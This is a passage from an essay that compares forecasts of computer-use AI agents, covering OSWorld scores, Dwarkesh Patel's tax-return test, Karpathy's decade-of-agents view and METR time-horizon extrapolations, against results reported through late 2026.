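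The sharp cutoff also made the forecast too high. On METR's curve, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent with a longer horizon still fails some short tasks. With a starting score of 45% and the slope METR borrowed from its software tests, two doublings of the horizon give a score of 73%, as does an eight-minute horizon. The forum's assumptions about pace were therefore compatible with the result, and the smoother curve removes almost all of the error.

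That agreement is somewhat suspect because this version of the calculation was done after the result came out. The agreement also depends on counting Agent S3. Against Epoch AI's original figure of 66.3%, the smoother curve would have been almost seven points too high.

Another forecast from July 2025 went wrong in the opposite direction. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* expected OSWorld scores to level off at around 70%, because its scripts checked changing websites against fixed answers. The faults were real, and XLANG Lab repaired many of them later that month, but some remained. Agents passed 70% anyway. Put together, the OSWorld forecasts look like this:

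| Forecast | When made | Predicted score | Best result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, median | Around the start of 2025 | 60% by December 2025 | 72.6% | 13 points too low |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | 65% by August 2025 | 60.8% | 4 points too high |
| Metaculus, median | June 2025 | 72.3% by December 2025 | 72.6% | Under 1 point too low |
| Forum extrapolation | Mid-2025 | About 80% by December 2025 | 72.6% | 7 points too high |
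| Commenter's ceiling | July 2025 | About 70%, no date | 90.2% in July 2026 | 20 points too low |

Composite systems produced all of the best results in the table. If only single models are counted, AI 2027's error grows to 21 points and the survey's error shrinks.

### Patel's tax return

An accurate benchmark forecast may not show when an agent will be worth using. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a more practical test in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, responding to two Anthropic researchers who expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. Under his test, such an agent would do someone's taxes from start to finish, which means finding the receipts, asking people for missing invoices, deciding which expenses count and submitting the return.

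One of Patel's three reasons for doubt was slow feedback. An agent learns from an attempt only after finding out whether it worked, which might take two hours of clicking for a tax return. Screenshots also take more computing to process than text. As tasks get longer, the agent therefore learns less from the same amount of computing.

The second reason was a lack of data. Language models learned to write from an enormous amount of text on the internet, but no comparable record exists of people working at their computers. The third was that training methods that look simple in hindsight often take years to get right. Patel gives even odds that by 2028 an AI will do taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager, and even odds that by 2032 an AI will learn on the job as easily as a person does.

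The shortage of data held agents back less than Patel expected. Developers generated practice tasks automatically and trained small models on the successful runs of stronger ones. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for web browsers and Excel.

Patel saw this as a weakness because people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argued that the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AI with general human ability isn't close if they won't. The OS-Omni results fit this criticism well, since agents beat people on Linux but fell far behind them on iOS. But a company that wants invoices copied between two programs doesn't need an agent that can learn any program. Agents that have practiced the most common programs could automate a lot of office work even if Patel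 is right about general ability.

Slow feedback hasn't prevented fast progress on long tasks either. The best strict score on OSWorld's long workflows rose from 20.6% in June 2026 to 55% in November, and the change of release probably explains only part of that gain. Faster agents also shorten the wait for feedback. OpenAI puts GPT-6 Astra's time at about 40 minutes per task, well under the two hours Patel had in mind.

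Even so, how easily work can be checked does seem to affect what AI learns to do well. The evidence comes from programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of four. If screen work follows the same pattern, agents will improve fastest on tasks where a script can check the result, and more slowly on jobs such as judging whether a dinner was a business expense.

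Filing a tax return also requires the skills that OSWorld 2.0 (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) found agents were worst at, such as keeping track of constraints and asking instead of guessing. The most similar task in the test is an expense claim, which the agent submitted with mistakes.

### What a completed Form 1040 proves

OpenAI has since demonstrated an agent filling in a Form 1040, the main US income tax return. This is a real advance, since in mid-2025 the best agents failed more than half of OSWorld's short tasks. It shows that an agent can, at least once, enter figures into a long form that leaves little room for error.

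In Patel's test, the hardest work comes before the agent fills in the form. It has to notice that a receipt is missing, find out who has it and decide what to do if nobody replies. An agent that starts with the documents already collected and organized skips that work. A viewer also has to check the figures against the original records, because a wrong deduction looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

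A demonstration also doesn't show how often the agent fails. If an agent completes a return correctly 20% of the time and its developer records ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one will succeed, and the developer can publish that one. OpenAI labels the clips in its GPT-6 Astra announcement as edited excerpts, with times taken from the full runs. Such editing is normal for a product launch, but viewers don't see the pauses, corrections or discarded attempts.

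A better test would cover a few hundred tax returns from people with different jobs and incomplete records, with an accountant checking each one. Without such evidence, the Anthropic researchers' forecast looks unlikely to come true by the end of this month. The best agent still fails almost half of the workflows in OSWorld 2.1, and few people would call an assistant with that record reliable. It is too early to judge Patel's forecast of 2028, but it looks less cautious now than it did in 2025.

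### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, gave a longer estimate on Patel's podcast on 17 October 2025. AI companies had called 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy said this would be the decade of agents. He answered "Actually making it work" when Patel asked about the bottlenecks (FutureSearch, 2025).

Karpathy used "agent" to mean something a company could employ in place of a person. He argued that the agents of 2025 couldn't do that because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and computers poorly, and forgot what people had taught them. Drawing on his years at Tesla, he also argued that improving a demonstration from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as reaching 90%, and that reaching 99.9% takes about as much again. Self-driving cars were impressive in demonstrations decades before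 they carried paying passengers.

The point about nines is a good one, and the models of reliability described earlier allow a rough check. If horizons double every four months, the models imply that going from 50% to 95% success takes 15 to 25 months, and going from 95% to 99% takes another nine to 16. Agents that complete a task half the time today would then complete it 99% of the time in two to three and a half years, which is a long wait but much less than a decade. The estimate would be wrong if the last few percent are unusual cases that general improvement doesn't fix, as Karpathy's experience with cars would suggest.

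Karpathy's ten-year forecast is a feeling he averaged from about 15 years of experience with predictions, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. Mowshowitz replies that a decade seems like an eternity, and that many of the details holding back computer use could be solved quickly if someone put in the work.

Mowshowitz has been right so far on the details. Dragging, for example, improved greatly between two versions of Claude Opus. Karpathy's forecast of a decade is harder to judge because it depends on the meaning of "agent". He was far too pessimistic if copying invoices under supervision counts, but nothing published in 2026 refutes him if an agent has to replace an employee, learn the job and need no more checking than a colleague would.

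Other skeptics gave no date. The journalist Timothy B. Lee tried several products in June 2025 and stated his conclusion in the title of his article, *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end* (Lee, 2025). He found Operator the best of the products but wasn't impressed. His conclusion was wrong about the technology within months, but it was a much better judgment of those products, given how many users ChatGPT Agent lost that autumn.

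### Forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasts that give dates for OSWorld 2.0 scores are hard to find. Most recent forecasts cover much broader milestones that would include computer use. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

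An AI that could do all white-collar work would have to handle software that has no API, so the forecast implies at least the same chance of expert-level screen control by then. But the forecast was based mainly on a METR report rather than on studies of screen control. In the report, METR put Anthropic's current pace of progress at roughly double what it had been in the past, and attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. Computer use will benefit if that speeds up every skill, but if it mainly improves programming, the forecast could be right about AI research and still too early for the work of an accounts department.

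The same group has revised its forecasts several times. In January 2026, The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the group had moved its estimate for fully autonomous coding from 2027 into the 2030s. By April the group was moving its dates earlier again because programming agents had improved faster than it expected, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update then brought the group's forecasts for an AI that can replace human AI researchers forward to 2027.

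A careful forecaster should revise in both directions as evidence arrives, but changes of several years within 11 months also show how uncertain each estimate was. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November revision and puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The article also lists Patel among those who have updated their views.

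METR's curve can give a more modest forecast for screen control. If the tasks in OSWorld 2.1 are about as long as those in the June release, Fable 5.2's strict score of 55% corresponds to a 50% time horizon of about two hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would be 16 hours in November 2027, and the score would be about 87%. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the score would be about 76%.

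This is a rough extrapolation and not METR's own. Scores could end up lower because of faulty checks, or higher if research speeds up. Even at 87%, an agent would leave about one in eight long workflows unfinished, and someone would have to identify them.

### Which way the errors run

The OSWorld forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. The survey's median was too low, AI 2027 and the forum extrapolation were too high, and Metaculus was almost exact. Epoch AI reports that the survey's participants also underestimated scores on a cybersecurity test by 20 points, overestimated those on the SWE-bench software test by seven, and were nearly right on mathematics and machine-learning research.

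The errors look more one-sided in 2026, when forecasters of AI progress have mostly been too cautious. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) expected the growth of software horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of this by November. By early March, *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) considered its author's mid-January prediction about software horizons clearly too conservative. These examples are weak evidence about screen control because they come from programming and mathematics, and because forecasters who have just been surprised may be more likely to write about it.

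Forecasters have been less accurate about AI's effects outside the tests. AI Digest's participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

They were also overconfident about revenue. Some participants gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 57.7% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 85.8% of the OSWorld ranges, though the OSWorld count appears to use the uncorrected result. The survey's outdated starting figure for revenue explains part of the miss, but Epoch AI thinks most of it came from extraordinary growth.

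Epoch AI connects these results to another of Patel's observations, that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the pessimists predict. Revenue is the obvious exception, but it is a poor measure of computer use because customers pay these companies mainly for other things, such as chat and programming. Patel's description fits screen control in 2025 well. Scores ended the year above the survey's median, but ChatGPT Agent fell far short of OpenAI's internal goal for weekly users.

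That goal was not a forecast, since companies set goals partly to motivate people. But it is the closest thing on record to a numerical expectation of how many people would use a screen-controlling agent, and it was wrong by a factor of about 16 if it covered all of ChatGPT's users. The largest error in a dated OSWorld forecast, measured against the best system of any kind, was 13 points. Forecasters could use weekly user counts to test whether 2026 was different, but the companies that have them seldom publish them.
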